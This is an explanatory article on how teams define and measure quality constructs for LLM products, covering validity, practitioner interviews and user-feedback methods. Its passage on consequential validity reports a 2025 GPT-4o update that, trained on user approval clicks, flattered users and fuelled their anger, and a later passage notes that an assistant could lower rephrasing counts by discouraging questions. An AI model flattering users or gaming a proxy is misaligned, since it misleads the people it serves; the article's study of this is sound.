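# Deriving evaluation constructs for AI products from users, developers, domain experts and stakeholders

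## What an evaluation construct is

An evaluation construct is a quality on which people judge an AI product or its outputs, such as whether its answers stay true to their source documents or whether its tone suits the reader. The term comes from the social sciences, where, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), it means a theoretical quantity that cannot be measured directly the way height can. Products built on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, depend on constructs more than most software does because they produce open-ended text, most requests have many acceptable answers, and there is rarely an answer key. Someone has to decide which qualities to measure before such text can be scored.

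Suppose a bank tells the team behind its customer assistant that replies must be "appropriate". A customer writes that her father has died and asks how to close his account. The assistant replies with only an accurate list of documents and the address of a branch. One colleague gives the reply five out of five because it is correct, civil and within what a bank may advise. Another gives it two because it reads like a reply to someone changing their address. Scoring more carefully would not resolve their disagreement, because they are scoring different qualities and "appropriate" covers both. A practitioner interviewed for *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) had narrowed the same word to "appropriate tone and persona for context". That definition would favour the second colleague's score and leave the correctness of the document list to another construct.

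### Construct, metric, threshold and criterion

Van der Maden and colleagues distinguish between constructs, measurements, metrics and thresholds, which teams tend to conflate. A construct is what the team wants to assess. A measurement makes it observable, for instance through a user's rating or an expert's written opinion. A metric is a measurement that produces a number, and a threshold is the level that counts as good enough. In their example, accuracy is the construct, the F1 score is the metric, and "F1 above 0.95" is the threshold.

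The F1 score combines precision, the share of flagged items that deserved the flag, with recall, the share of deserving items that the system caught:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a filter reads 10,000 messages, of which 120 are abusive. It flags 100 messages and is right about 90 of them. Its precision is 0.90, its recall is 0.75 and its F1 is about 0.82, well short of the 0.95 threshold. But the filter handled 9,960 messages correctly, so a team that measured the share of correct decisions would report 99.6% and ship it. That team and a team using F1 would both say they had measured accuracy. Whether the threshold should be 0.95 or 0.90 depends on how much harm a missed message does and who bears it, and can't be derived from a formula.

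Van der Maden and colleagues call the threshold a "criterion", while most work on scoring LLM outputs uses that word for a statement to check. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), for example, defines a criterion as a textual statement describing a property of an ideal response. *HealthBench*, a test built on health conversations, includes the physician-written criterion "Explains indication for insulin therapy", worth five points. From here on, "criterion" means such a statement, and "threshold" means the level that counts as good enough.

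A rubric is a set of criteria that people use together to score an output. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), distinguishes rubrics by how finely they divide quality. A holistic rubric gives one overall judgement, an analytic rubric gives a separate score for each dimension, and an atomic rubric breaks quality into yes-or-no statements. In an atomic rubric, each statement carries a weight, the weights add up to one, and the score is the sum of the weights of the statements that the output satisfies. The bank's team might give 0.5 to "lists the correct documents", 0.3 to "acknowledges the death" and 0.2 to "says where to get help in person". The reply above would then score 0.7, because it meets every criterion except acknowledging the death. The colleagues may still disagree, but they can now identify which criterion or weight they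 disagree about.

Increasingly, an LLM judge does the checking. This is a language model that receives an output together with instructions for scoring it. Teams like LLM judges because they are cheaper and faster than human raters. Teams still need to define the construct, because the model will fill in whatever the prompt leaves open.

### From a broad idea to a measurement

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain how a team can turn a word like "appropriate" into a number it can justify. They adapt a four-level framework that Robert Adcock and David Collier published in 2001 for political science, a field with long experience of measuring concepts like democracy and ideology. Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) work through all four levels in their study of AI-generated images, *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*.

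The starting point is the background concept, the full range of meanings people attach to a term. Johnson and colleagues began with "cultural appropriateness", or whether a generated picture shows an object the way the people it belongs to would want. One of their objects was the guide cane, a mobility aid that blind people hold diagonally across the body.

Systematization narrows that spread into a systematized concept, an explicit definition tied to things people can observe. The researchers showed pictures of guide canes to blind and low-vision people in the UK, using spoken descriptions where needed, and asked which ones could represent the object to the public and why. Participants repeatedly raised two concerns, that the cane had to be usable by a blind person and that nobody should mistake it for something that mostly sighted people use. The researchers wrote seven criteria under these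 concerns, including that the cane is a long stick with white sections and a tip at the bottom, and that it is neither a wooden walking stick nor striped like a candy cane. They left out red reflective tape because participants disagreed about it.

Operationalization turns the definition into a measurement instrument, which is whatever produces the judgements. Here there were two instruments. A member of the research team checked each picture against the criteria, and so did GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can read images. Either way, a picture passed only if it met every criterion.

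Application yields the measurements. Out of 50 guide-cane pictures from five image generators, the human checker passed 40% and GPT-4o passed 44%, and the two agreed on 84%. Their pass rates differed more for the Chundan Vallam, a racing boat from Kerala, where the human passed no pictures and GPT-4o passed 17%.

The fourth process, interrogation, means going back over the other three to check whether the definition and the instrument can be trusted. Johnson and colleagues compared the rubrics' results with the majority view in the workshops and found that they matched for over 80% of the pictures. They acknowledge that this is a fairly weak test, because the same workshop judgements were used to write the rubrics.

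Keeping the levels apart mainly helps a team see what kind of question it is arguing about. Blind people can answer the conceptual question of whether red tape belongs on a guide cane without knowing anything about language models. Why GPT-4o passes boats that a knowledgeable person rejects is an operational question for engineers. Wallach and colleagues argue that the separation lets people with no technical background join the debate about what a construct means, which they could otherwise do only by reading prompts and code.

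In practice, teams repeat these steps. *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), a study of how data scientists decide what their models should predict, cites several studies in which practitioners needed multiple rounds to reconcile their idea of a quality with the scores they got on actual outputs. A definition that seemed complete often turns out not to cover an example that comes up later.

### What a missing definition hides

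Wallach and colleagues complain that machine-learning researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) likewise calls systematization the step that current evaluations most often skip. The record is somewhat better than this suggests, at least for published benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 78.2% defined what they were meant to measure. But 47.8% of those definitions concerned something contested, with many possible meanings or no clear one, so a benchmark could define its subject and still leave the meaning in dispute.

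When a construct isn't defined, whoever or whatever does the scoring makes the choices that belong in the definition. Wallach and colleagues point to StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping, whose crowdworkers received only a high-level description of a stereotype. Each worker then had to decide alone whether a true generalization about a group counts as a stereotype.

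The same thing happens with LLM judges, even for an ordinary word like "fluency". Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, traced how different papers used SummEval, a collection of news summaries with human ratings. The original raters scored fluency from one to five, as the quality and grammar of individual sentences. In one later paper, the LLM judge also had to consider spelling and word choice, and scored from one to three. Another paper kept the original wording but labelled the bottom of the scale "disfluency", a term for disordered speech. In a third, the judge had to choose the "more fluent" summary, with no definition of fluency. All of these produce a fluency score, and a reader who sees only the scores can't tell that they are based on different instructions.

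Sometimes a hidden choice of definition produces the finding. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) withdrew an earlier claim about teams of LLM agents planning a trip together, one of which had been given a wrong destination. The claim was that sending every agent's messages to its teammates spread hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact. In a later run of the experiment, an LLM judge put the hallucination rate at 0.289 without message sharing and 0.554 with it. But the judge was instructed to count any statement incompatible with the facts, so it counted an agent that wrote "the booking record lists Lisbon, but the task says Barcelona" as hallucinating, even though the agent was pointing out a mistake. When Rodrigues re-scored the outputs to separate what agents asserted from what they reported a teammate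 as saying, the difference in asserted errors was about −0.02, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The new labels also come from LLM judges, have not yet been checked by humans, and cover only one experimental set-up, so the size of the correction may not carry over. Still, the definition of "hallucination" in the judge's prompt clearly did not match the conclusion that Rodrigues first drew.

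### Validity

Agarwal and colleagues describe two ways a written definition can fail. It can be too loose to settle what it covers, or so tight that it wrongly excludes some cases and wrongly includes others. Validity is how well a definition or measurement captures what it is meant to capture. Wallach and colleagues divide validity into several kinds of evidence, three of which matter most when a team is still choosing its constructs.

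A definition or measurement has face validity if it looks reasonable to someone who inspects it. Johnson and colleagues had GPT-4o write its own rubric for pictures of a braille notetaker, a device that blind people read by touch. The rubric required "a display for visual feedback", which anyone who uses a notetaker would immediately reject.

A definition has content validity if it covers the important parts of the concept and leaves out what does not belong. One AI-drafted definition that Agarwal and colleagues examined detected emotional support by searching for phrases such as "here for you", "listen" and "understand". That rule would count "I understand you wish to cancel" as emotional support and miss a kind reply that used other words. Some gaps are harder to spot. Wallach and colleagues imagine a list of ways text can demean people that omits calling disabled people "inspirational",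 an omission that disabled people would be likely to catch.

Consequential validity concerns what happens once people act on the measurements. The construct "the user approved of this reply" can be a tolerable sign of quality, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but it can stop being one once training rewards approval. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o whose training used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from users as an additional signal. The company later said, in a post that Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes, that the changes had weakened its primary signal. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger, and the company began withdrawing it after three days.

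The remaining kinds compare scores with something outside the instrument. Convergent validity means the scores agree with those from a trusted measure of the same or a similar quality. Discriminant validity means they differ from scores for a different quality, so that a measure of demeaning text does not just pick up hostile text. Predictive validity means they predict related events. Hypothesis validity means they match what people already know, for instance that demeaning text draws complaints.

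Teams easily mistake reliability, or consistency, for validity. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) reports a test of seven LLM judges on pairs of texts that differed by a small edit. On a scale where one is perfect, the judges scored 0.945 for keeping their verdict when the edit did not affect the construct, but only 0.319 for changing it when the edit did. For example, rewriting a claim to express stronger commitment mostly did not change the verdict. Steady agreement among judges is therefore weak evidence that they measure the right thing.

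### Where constructs come from

Van der Maden and colleagues found that product teams drew on four sources to define evaluation constructs: user feedback, developers' own observation of outputs, domain experts and discussions with stakeholders. Each can provide information that the others tend to lack.

Users know what they were trying to do and how the reply seemed to them. A tester told one team that its chatbot seemed patronizing, which nobody on the team had felt. But users often cannot tell whether a confident answer is true.

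Developers see outputs in bulk, including ones no user complained about, so they can notice when the same failure recurs in different wording. But they also know what the system was supposed to do, which makes it hard for them to judge how it comes across to someone who doesn't.

Domain experts, people with professional knowledge of the task such as doctors or lawyers, catch substantive errors in text that reads well. For example, one wrong word can invalidate an otherwise correct clinical report, and it takes a clinician to identify that word.

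Stakeholders are people who have an interest in the product or are affected by it, including managers, clients, regulators and the people it describes. Some of them never use it. They can identify obligations to people outside the conversation, and in workshops they can test definitions that others have drafted. The blind participants who ruled out candy-striped canes were speaking as stakeholders, because they were concerned with how strangers would picture the objects blind people use every day.

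## What product teams say they do: interviews and surveys

The idea that teams draw constructs from four sources comes from interviews with practitioners, so its weight depends on who was interviewed and how. Between February and May 2025, van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 people who work on LLM products: six researchers, four designers, four software engineers, three data scientists and two marketers. They recruited them through professional networks, social media and industry conferences. The employers ranged from firms of fewer than five people to Fortune 500 companies, and the products included a speech system for hospitals, a voice assistant for cars and a creative writing tool. Most participants used a general-purpose model from an outside supplier rather than training their own. They instructed it with a prompt, and many also had it retrieve passages from stored documents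 before answering.

The first author held every interview over Zoom, each lasting 45 to 60 minutes, and stopped when new interviews mostly repeated earlier ones. Two authors separately labelled passages in three transcripts, compared their labels and agreed on a shared codebook, which they revised as they worked through the remaining transcripts. They identified ten activities from the labelled passages.

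| Activity | What participants described | People (of 19) |
|---|---|---|
| User feedback | Collecting users' reactions during development and after launch | 17 |
| Expert evaluation | Working with domain experts throughout a project | 15 |
| Construct extraction | Turning broad ideas and observations into qualities to judge | 14 |
| Metric selection | Choosing measures that the team can interpret and act on | 14 |
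| Automated tests | Running standard scores, benchmarks or LLM judges | 13 |
| Alignment work | Holding sessions to agree on what to evaluate | 13 |
| Vibe checks | Trying the system informally and noting an impression | 12 |
| Systematizing | Turning one-off checks into reusable tools | 11 |
| Advocacy | Arguing inside the company for time and money to evaluate | 10 |
| Documentation | Recording definitions, prompts and decisions for later projects | 6 |

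The counts show how many interviewees described an activity in a loosely structured conversation, so they aren't a reliable ranking. Someone who never mentioned documentation may still keep good notes. The 19 also aren't a random sample of such practitioners, and even if they were, 12 out of 19 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 41% to 81%. The interviews do establish that people in quite different companies do these things, and they give some idea of why.

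### How vague words became constructs

Teams usually began construct extraction with a word they all accepted but could not score. A participant working on a document-search platform for businesses took "useful" to mean "saves money or improves quality". On an educational platform, "engaging" became "storyline quality and interaction effectiveness".

These definitions are better than the words they replaced, but they are unfinished. Nobody can tell from a single reply whether it saved money, so the first half of "useful" needs evidence from the customer's work. The second half doesn't define "quality". Because "or" joins the two halves, the team could call a reply useful if it cut costs but made the work worse. A story can also meet one part of "engaging" but not the other, since a student may enjoy it but find the exercise inside it clumsy. These two parts are separate constructs, and the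 team should probably score them separately.

Thirteen participants said that establishing clear constructs was difficult. One of them didn't know what "good" looked like until real people were using the product. She also explained how a definition can fail in a new setting. A list of forbidden words may be an adequate test of "appropriate content" in an office tool, but in a music catalogue the lyrics contain all of those words and some artists use them in their names. At another company, people dropped relevance because they thought it was too hard to measure.

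Ten participants had trouble agreeing with colleagues on what the evaluation was for. On a legal research product, the employer worried most about hallucinations, while the engineers were adjusting technical settings and the users probably cared about something else. One team adopted groundedness, meaning that the customer's documents support the answer, partly because colleagues objected to it least. Thirteen participants also struggled to choose an evaluation method, and ten faced practical barriers such as inadequate hardware or too few experts.

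### The results-actionability gap

The most common difficulty, which 17 of the 19 described, was that teams had evaluation results but couldn't turn them into improvements. Van der Maden and colleagues call this the results-actionability gap.

One team's chatbot seemed patronizing to a tester, a young Black woman. The team accepted her complaint and wanted to address it, but they couldn't tell from her remark what to change. The problem might have been the tone set by the prompt, the persona they had written, the length of the replies or the order of the conversation.

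A score can leave a team just as stuck. Another participant described getting 4.6 out of ten and not knowing how to raise it. An LLM product combines a model, a prompt, a retrieval system and various settings, and a poor answer may come from how these interact rather than from any single part. One participant's team sometimes found it easier to start again.

Deciding what to do about a bad score is a different problem from finding which component caused it. One participant asked her colleagues what they would do about a groundedness score of 0.5, and whether they would withdraw the product over bad scores. Nobody would answer. The team had no threshold and no agreement on what should happen if the product missed one, so knowing which component had caused the 0.5 would not have helped much.

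All this suggests that before adopting a construct, a team should ask what it would do about a low score. Van der Maden and colleagues recommend writing down, for each component, its most likely failure, how the team would detect it and what the team could adjust. A narrower construct often makes that easier. Suppose the chatbot's developers had asked the woman to mark the lines that bothered her, and she marked three places where it explained words she had just used correctly. Developers can look for "explains terms the user already knows" in other conversations, and the instructions about explaining terms would be an obvious place to start fixing it. This construct would miss other patronizing behavior, such as praise for trivial achievements, so the team would still need to ask her about the broader complaint after the repair.

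Even a narrow construct doesn't identify a cause. To find one, van der Maden and colleagues advise changing one thing at a time and recording the effect. With LLMs, each change needs repeated tests because the same input can produce different outputs. One participant described a system that worked "two times in five". If its developers edit the prompt and get a good reply from a single try, they have learned very little, because the old prompt would have produced one 40% of the time. Three good replies in a row are stronger evidence, because the old prompt would produce them only 6.4% of the time (0.4³) if the tries are independent.

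A team can also take actionability too far by keeping only the constructs it already knows how to improve. *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (Harvey, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) found signs of this in interviews, held between June and August 2024, with 12 practitioners who measure representational harms. These harms occur when a system demeans a social group, portrays it less favourably than others or fails to recognize that it exists. Five participants said they tended to give low priority to measuring a harm when they had no clear way of reducing it, and one explained that there are only so many hours in a week. That is reasonable for one engineer, but if a whole company works this way, nobody measures the harms that can't yet be fixed, which makes it harder to argue for the research that might fix them.

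Harvey and colleagues mainly studied why practitioners rarely use the published datasets and tools for measuring such harms. All 12 participants had rejected some as too general for their product. Seven complained that the designers had not clearly defined the concept they meant to measure. One participant examined a dataset meant to reveal gender bias in hate-speech detectors and found that many examples merely contained gendered words. So a team that hopes to borrow a construct will often have to redefine it for its own users.

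Harvey and colleagues got one interview from 73 cold emails, and many people declined because of confidentiality agreements. People who had struggled with the published tools may have been more willing to talk. The researchers therefore say they can identify difficulties but can't estimate how common they are.

### Earlier studies of the same habits

Researchers had described several of these habits before ChatGPT existed. In *Deconstructing NLG Evaluation*, Zhou, Daumé and colleagues (2022) interviewed 18 people and surveyed 61 who worked on natural language generation (NLG), the field that develops programs that write text. About half of the survey respondents worked only in universities. When the interviewers asked about quality, some people answered with a metric. One wanted a text generator that was "good" and offered its perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as evidence.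 That answer includes no construct, because it doesn't specify what a good generator should do for a reader.

In the survey, 77% of respondents said they always or often read outputs by hand, but only 38% of those, or about 29% of all respondents, usually followed a formal method. Still, 71% considered practitioners' own inspection reliable, compared with 50% for automatic metrics. Measures based on how people use a released system ranked highest, with 89% considering them reliable, but only 30% of respondents regularly evaluated with users in deployed settings.

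Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, studied product teams at Microsoft. They interviewed 26 people, then emailed a survey to 12,878 employees and received 332 responses, 182 of them for the part about LLMs. The engineers had trouble with constructs too. One said the hardest thing had been deciding what counted as a bug, and the team had argued about it many times. In the survey, 76.6% reported manual effort in testing and 46.5% agreed that teams chose metrics ad hoc.

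Many had begun to treat choosing measures as research. Of those surveyed, 57% had defined their own metrics through repeated discussion with colleagues and domain experts, and only 2% had tried this and found it useless. Half (50.6%) had tried LLM judges for subjective qualities such as fluency, but 33.8% had tried setting clear rubrics and scoring rules. If the same people answered both questions, at least one in six had used an LLM judge without trying to set rubrics and rules, which leaves much of the definition of those qualities to the model. The high satisfaction rates reflect respondents' opinions, and Nahar and colleagues did not test whether any of the practices improved a product.

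Van der Maden and colleagues misreport three of these figures. They write that 77% of the NLG practitioners evaluated primarily to publish papers, but 77% named papers as one goal among several. They present 76.6% as the share of effort that Microsoft teams spend on manual testing, but it is the share of respondents who reported manual effort. They also say that only 36.3% had proper evaluation mechanisms, but Nahar and colleagues give that figure with their statement that many teams lack them.

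### More recent surveys

In December 2025 and January 2026, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 27 AI product companies linked to a startup accelerator for *AlphaEval*. Seven had no explicit evaluation criteria. Nine relied solely on inspecting a small set of examples by hand, and three had structured test sets with automated scoring. At 19 of the companies, developers did the testing alongside their other work. Seventeen companies had low confidence that an update to the model or prompt made their product better, and two had no confidence. In answers to open questions about what the companies needed, the strongest theme was automated evaluation that would locate problems, rank them and recommend what to do next. These companies apparently also face the results-actionability gap.

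*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on 20 case studies and on survey responses about 86 agents in production or pilot use. Agents are LLM systems that carry out tasks in several steps using other software. The paper reports that 74% depend primarily on human evaluation and 52% use LLM judges. But only 31 people answered that question, and they could tick several methods, so the answers show that people check the outputs of about 23 systems, not that this is the main method. The interviews are more informative. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark of their own, and every team with an LLM judge also had people reviewing outputs. Two teams sent the judge's low-confidence cases to experts and checked a random sample of the rest.

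### A passing stage or a lasting response

Practitioners thus relied on their own reading of outputs before ChatGPT and still did in early 2026. This may be a stopgap until better metrics are available. Van der Maden and colleagues think it is, in some contexts, a necessary adaptation to how LLMs behave, and that researchers should help teams do it well rather than try to replace it.

They attribute the opposite view to the two earlier studies, which is only partly fair. The phrase "in-between phase", which they cite from the NLG study, came from one interviewee, who was describing people using every automatic metric they could find. Zhou and colleagues themselves asked practitioners to be explicit about how they read outputs and how that reading shapes their decisions. Nahar and colleagues do describe manual testing as laborious and inefficient, but one of their interviewees said it could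 never be fully automated because it "requires us to keep our brain on". The hope for something more objective comes at least as much from practitioners as from researchers. The companies in the accelerator survey asked for objective standards, and one of van der Maden and colleagues' participants called the team's own methods "not at all scientific".

Van der Maden and colleagues give four reasons for expecting human impressions to remain necessary. General-purpose models aren't tailored to any particular product, so published benchmarks reveal little about a given use. Outputs vary, and people legitimately disagree about which are good. Familiar metrics no longer make it obvious what to fix. Teams don't think new evaluation tools are worth the effort of learning them.

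Easier tools could remove the last of these reasons, and better diagnostic methods might weaken the third. Repeated runs can deal with much of the variation. Disagreement between people seems to be the strongest reason. When one user finds a chatbot patronizing and another doesn't, a more precise instrument can record both reactions, but somebody still has to decide whose reaction should guide the product's design.

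How soon a team learns that an output was wrong also matters. Pan and colleagues note that developers of coding agents can compile and test the code, whereas developers of an AI insurance agent may learn of a mistake only through financial losses or delays to a patient's approval. Like van der Maden and colleagues, they think that human involvement may last. But much of the involvement they describe is approving an agent's actions, not deciding what makes an action good. A company might hand most of the checking to software and still need people to decide on the constructs. The dispute would be clearer if both sides distinguished between these jobs.

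In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) take a position between the two by trying to formalize the impressions. They surveyed 51 volunteers, mostly technical people and not necessarily members of product teams. Of these, 82% had vibe-tested a model, and 83% wanted tools to make the process more structured or automated. The researchers then divided vibe testing into what a person tries and how they judge the answer, and built software that imitates both for a described user. When coding problems were rewritten for a simulated beginner, one model's win rate over another rose from 3% to 77%. Rewriting them without the personal details raised it only to 6%, which suggests that the choice of what to try can reverse a ranking. However, LLMs judged the answers in place of beginners, so it remains open whether real beginners would agree.

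Self-reports can't show whether teams read outputs only until better metrics arrive or will always need to, because teams would report the same practice either way. A shortage of staff would also explain the findings, and is plausible at the 19 companies where developers test alongside their other work. Researchers would learn more by giving well-staffed teams good metrics, then checking whether the teams still relied on impressions and whether the products improved.

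Zhou's and Harvey's teams share two members, and both started from a theory of measurement that separates a concept from its metric, which makes undefined concepts easy to notice. Van der Maden and colleagues acknowledge that their backgrounds incline them to emphasize social causes and to see some difficulties as fundamental. They also acknowledge that people may not do what they say they do, particularly with something as informal as a vibe check. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) similarly notes that surveys and interviews give limited insight into how teams reach decisions in context.

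*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026) examines the tests, safeguards, configuration files and documentation of 157 open-source agent projects. Unlike interview and survey answers, these files don't depend on anyone's memory. But a developer who tries a chatbot for ten minutes and dislikes its tone may leave no file, and test scripts rarely record why their authors chose one construct over another.

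## User feedback: ratings, comments, behaviour and observed sessions

Users of a released product constantly leave records of their reactions, unlike developers who try it informally. They click thumbs up or down, complain in the chat, rephrase a question or give up. A team can start from any of these to find a construct. A complaint usually gives more detail about what went wrong than a click does. Every way of collecting reactions misses some of the people whose reactions matter.

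### Ratings and menus of reasons

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down records whether one person liked one reply. A star rating also records how much they liked it, but not why. Six of the practitioners van der Maden and colleagues interviewed questioned how useful such simple signals are. One, a researcher on a legal product, said that legal research has "very specific ways that it can go wrong" and that a binary rating can't show which one occurred.

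Suppose a lawyer asks whether a landlord may keep a tenant's deposit, and clicks thumbs-down on the answer. The answer may have cited a case that doesn't exist, relied on a ruling that a higher court later reversed, applied the law of the wrong state, or been correct but three pages long. Each of these faults belongs to a different construct, and the team can't tell from the click which one occurred. Such clicks help the team find conversations worth reading, but it has to read them to derive the constructs.

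Most users never click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and those who do may not be typical. Suppose 200 of 1,000 users are dissatisfied, and 6% of the dissatisfied and 3% of the satisfied click. The team would receive 12 thumbs-down and 24 thumbs-up, and conclude that a third of its users are dissatisfied when only a fifth are. Clicks also can't reveal errors that users miss. For example, a lawyer who doesn't know that a ruling cited in the answer was reversed may well click thumbs-up.

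The bias can also go in the opposite direction. *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models* (Lin, Neville and colleagues, 2024) compared clicks with written reactions over one week of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Users gave more positive feedback through clicks and more negative feedback in writing. The comparison is approximate because the researchers counted written reactions with two automatic classifiers, one for gratitude and one for complaints. Still, users would have seemed happier to a team that counted only clicks than to one that also read their messages.

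Some teams follow a thumbs-down with a menu of reasons. One of van der Maden and colleagues' participants described a list of the "most anticipated reasons for being dissatisfied". The answers show how often each reason applies, but the team chose the constructs before writing the menu, so the answers can only rank those constructs, not add new ones. People with an unlisted complaint must pick something close or leave. An "other" option with a text box partly fixes this. If many people use it for the same complaint, the menu probably lacks a construct.

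### Written comments

Comments can contain reasons that nobody anticipated, but they are rare and often too vague to use. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of about a million ChatGPT conversations that found feedback in only 3.89% of them. Much of that feedback was as vague as "wrong" or "The flow is not natural". A team reading the second comment learns that it may need a construct for flow, but not what flow means to the person who wrote it.

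Sharma and colleagues asked what stops people from giving chatbots the detailed feedback they give colleagues and students every day. They interviewed 16 regular users and identified four barriers, which concern common ground, verifiability, communication and informativeness. They then built a chat interface with six aids aimed at these barriers and had 20 people complete tasks with both it and ordinary ChatGPT. People gave more frequent and better feedback with the aids. Sparse comments therefore depend partly on the design of the interface, which a product team can change. Customers in a hurry may respond differently from study participants, though, and the comments will still leave out people who don't write any.

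*AutoLibra* (2025), a method for evaluating AI agents, turns open comments into constructs in two stages. An LLM first splits each comment into aspects, each of which ties a piece of feedback to something the agent did and marks it as positive or negative. "It found a good hotel but never asked about my budget" would yield a positive aspect about the choice of hotel and a negative one about proceeding without the budget. The LLM then groups similar aspects from many comments, and each group becomes a metric. Social scientists have long analysed interviews in a similar way, labelling passages and then looking for themes. Tying feedback to behaviour matters most when the comment is vague. If a user who disliked "the flow" was reacting to a reply that changed subject halfway through, developers can look for that in other replies.

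### Behaviour and live comparisons

What users do next can also show whether they were satisfied. Lin and colleagues treat repeated rephrasing of a question as a sign of dissatisfaction and a curious follow-up question as a sign of satisfaction. Behavioural data covers far more people than ratings do, because nobody has to volunteer it. But it still misses people who never tried the product or who left before the records begin, and it is hard to interpret. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *BoRP* that a long session may mean the user was absorbed or confused. Abandonment is just as ambiguous, since people stop writing when they have their answer and also when they give up on getting one. Whether users come back is easier to interpret, but the team finds out too late to guide quick revisions.

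User behaviour is more useful for choosing which conversations to read than as a construct. If many customers of a bank rephrase questions about card limits, someone should read those conversations. They may find that the assistant confuses credit cards with debit cards, and they can then define and check the construct "answers about the product the customer named". "Fewer rephrasings" would be a worse construct, because an assistant could achieve it by discouraging people from asking again.

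In an A/B test, the team gives a new version to a random group of users, keeps the others on the old one, and compares the groups. Because the groups are random, a difference between them probably comes from the version, so A/B tests are much better than ordinary usage records for establishing what a change did. But they can only compare measures the team has already chosen, so they are better for testing constructs than for suggesting them. When a version does unexpectedly well or badly, the team can sample conversations from both groups to look for the reason. A/B tests miss former users and any effects that take longer than the test to appear.

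Noise can easily hide small differences in A/B tests. Sun and colleagues replaced a satisfied-or-not measure with scores from one to five in their company's tests, which reduced the variance by a further 4.5%. A test could then reach the same precision with about 4.5% fewer users. That is useful on a large service, but it only makes the measurement of satisfaction more precise and doesn't address whether satisfaction was the right thing to measure.

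### Observed sessions

In a think-aloud session, someone uses the product while saying what they are trying to do, what they expect and what they make of the result. This captures the person's purpose, which clicks and usage records leave out. A participant who works on voice interfaces for cars told van der Maden and colleagues about sessions in which the system did something only roughly related to the request. The engineers in the room took it for a bug, but the user said it was cool and that it "just did what I wanted".

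The engineers and the user were applying different constructs. Suppose a driver remarks that the car is stuffy and the system opens a window instead of turning on the fan. An engineer scoring "carries out the specified action" will log a fault, while the driver, who wanted air, will pass the system on "achieves what I wanted".

The driver's pleasure isn't enough to decide which construct the team should adopt. The window may have opened by luck, and the driver might react very differently if the same remark opened it in heavy rain. The team could keep both constructs and weight them by the stakes of each task. Achieving the user's purpose may be enough for music and ventilation, but users need the system to do the same thing every time when they call an emergency number. Without the session, the engineers would probably have repaired behaviour that a user liked, without realising that there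 was a choice of constructs.

Observed sessions are slow, so teams hold few of them, and the participants are people with the time and willingness to be watched. Participants may also be more patient than they would be alone. A single session can show that a reaction occurs, but not how common it is. To find out how common it is, a team can turn the reaction into a criterion and look for it in the logs.

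### From conversation logs to criteria

Logs contain both written reactions and behaviour, but far too much for anyone to read. In an account of its web Copilot, Microsoft describes the messages people send during a conversation as a new kind of feedback, alongside clicks, ratings and surveys. In 2024 its researchers published two methods that use an LLM to derive criteria from such messages. Lin and colleagues developed SPUR (Supervised Prompting for User satisfaction Rubrics). *RUBICON* (Biyani, Bajpai and colleagues, 2024) adapts SPUR to specialized assistants. The general procedure has six steps, illustrated here with the bank's assistant.

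1. **Sample conversations.** The sample should include long ones. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found in two public collections of chats that later turns often contain negative feedback, while positive feedback is rare, so a sample of opening exchanges would miss many complaints.
2. **Label each conversation as satisfying or not.** SPUR used the thumbs that users had clicked. An LLM can also infer satisfaction from the text, but less reliably than its accuracy suggests. In *WildFeedback* (2024), GPT-4 was 91.7% accurate at detecting signs of satisfaction, but its precision was only about 73%, so roughly a quarter of the signs it reported weren't there.
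3. **Extract reasons.** The LLM receives one conversation with its label and gives up to three reasons for the label. For the bank, one might be "the customer asked about a credit card and got instructions for a debit card".
4. **Group the reasons.** SPUR feeds them to the LLM in batches. After each batch the LLM writes a list of ten patterns, which it receives again with the next batch and revises.
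5. **Write criteria.** "The reply concerns a different product from the one the customer named" would cover the card case and many others. Biyani and colleagues asked for short, simple statements because LLMs score complicated ones inconsistently.
6. **Test the criteria on held-out conversations.** These are labelled conversations that played no part in the earlier steps. If the criteria describe what satisfied and dissatisfied people, they should separate the two groups here as well.

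SPUR produces ten criteria for satisfaction and ten for dissatisfaction. For each one, GPT-4 decides whether the conversation fits. A criterion that doesn't fit scores zero, and one that does scores from one to ten for its likely effect on the user. The total for a conversation is

R = (s₁ + … + s₁₀) − (d₁ + … + d₁₀)

where the s terms are the satisfaction scores and the d terms the dissatisfaction scores.

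Lin and colleagues applied SPUR to 50,000 anonymized Bing Copilot conversations and derived the criteria from about 400 of them. On held-out conversations, SPUR reached an F1 of 0.754 in predicting whether the user gave a thumbs up or thumbs down, compared with 0.683 for GPT-4 without the criteria. A simple statistical model that used numerical representations of the text reached 0.733, but it doesn't produce reasons from which constructs could be derived.

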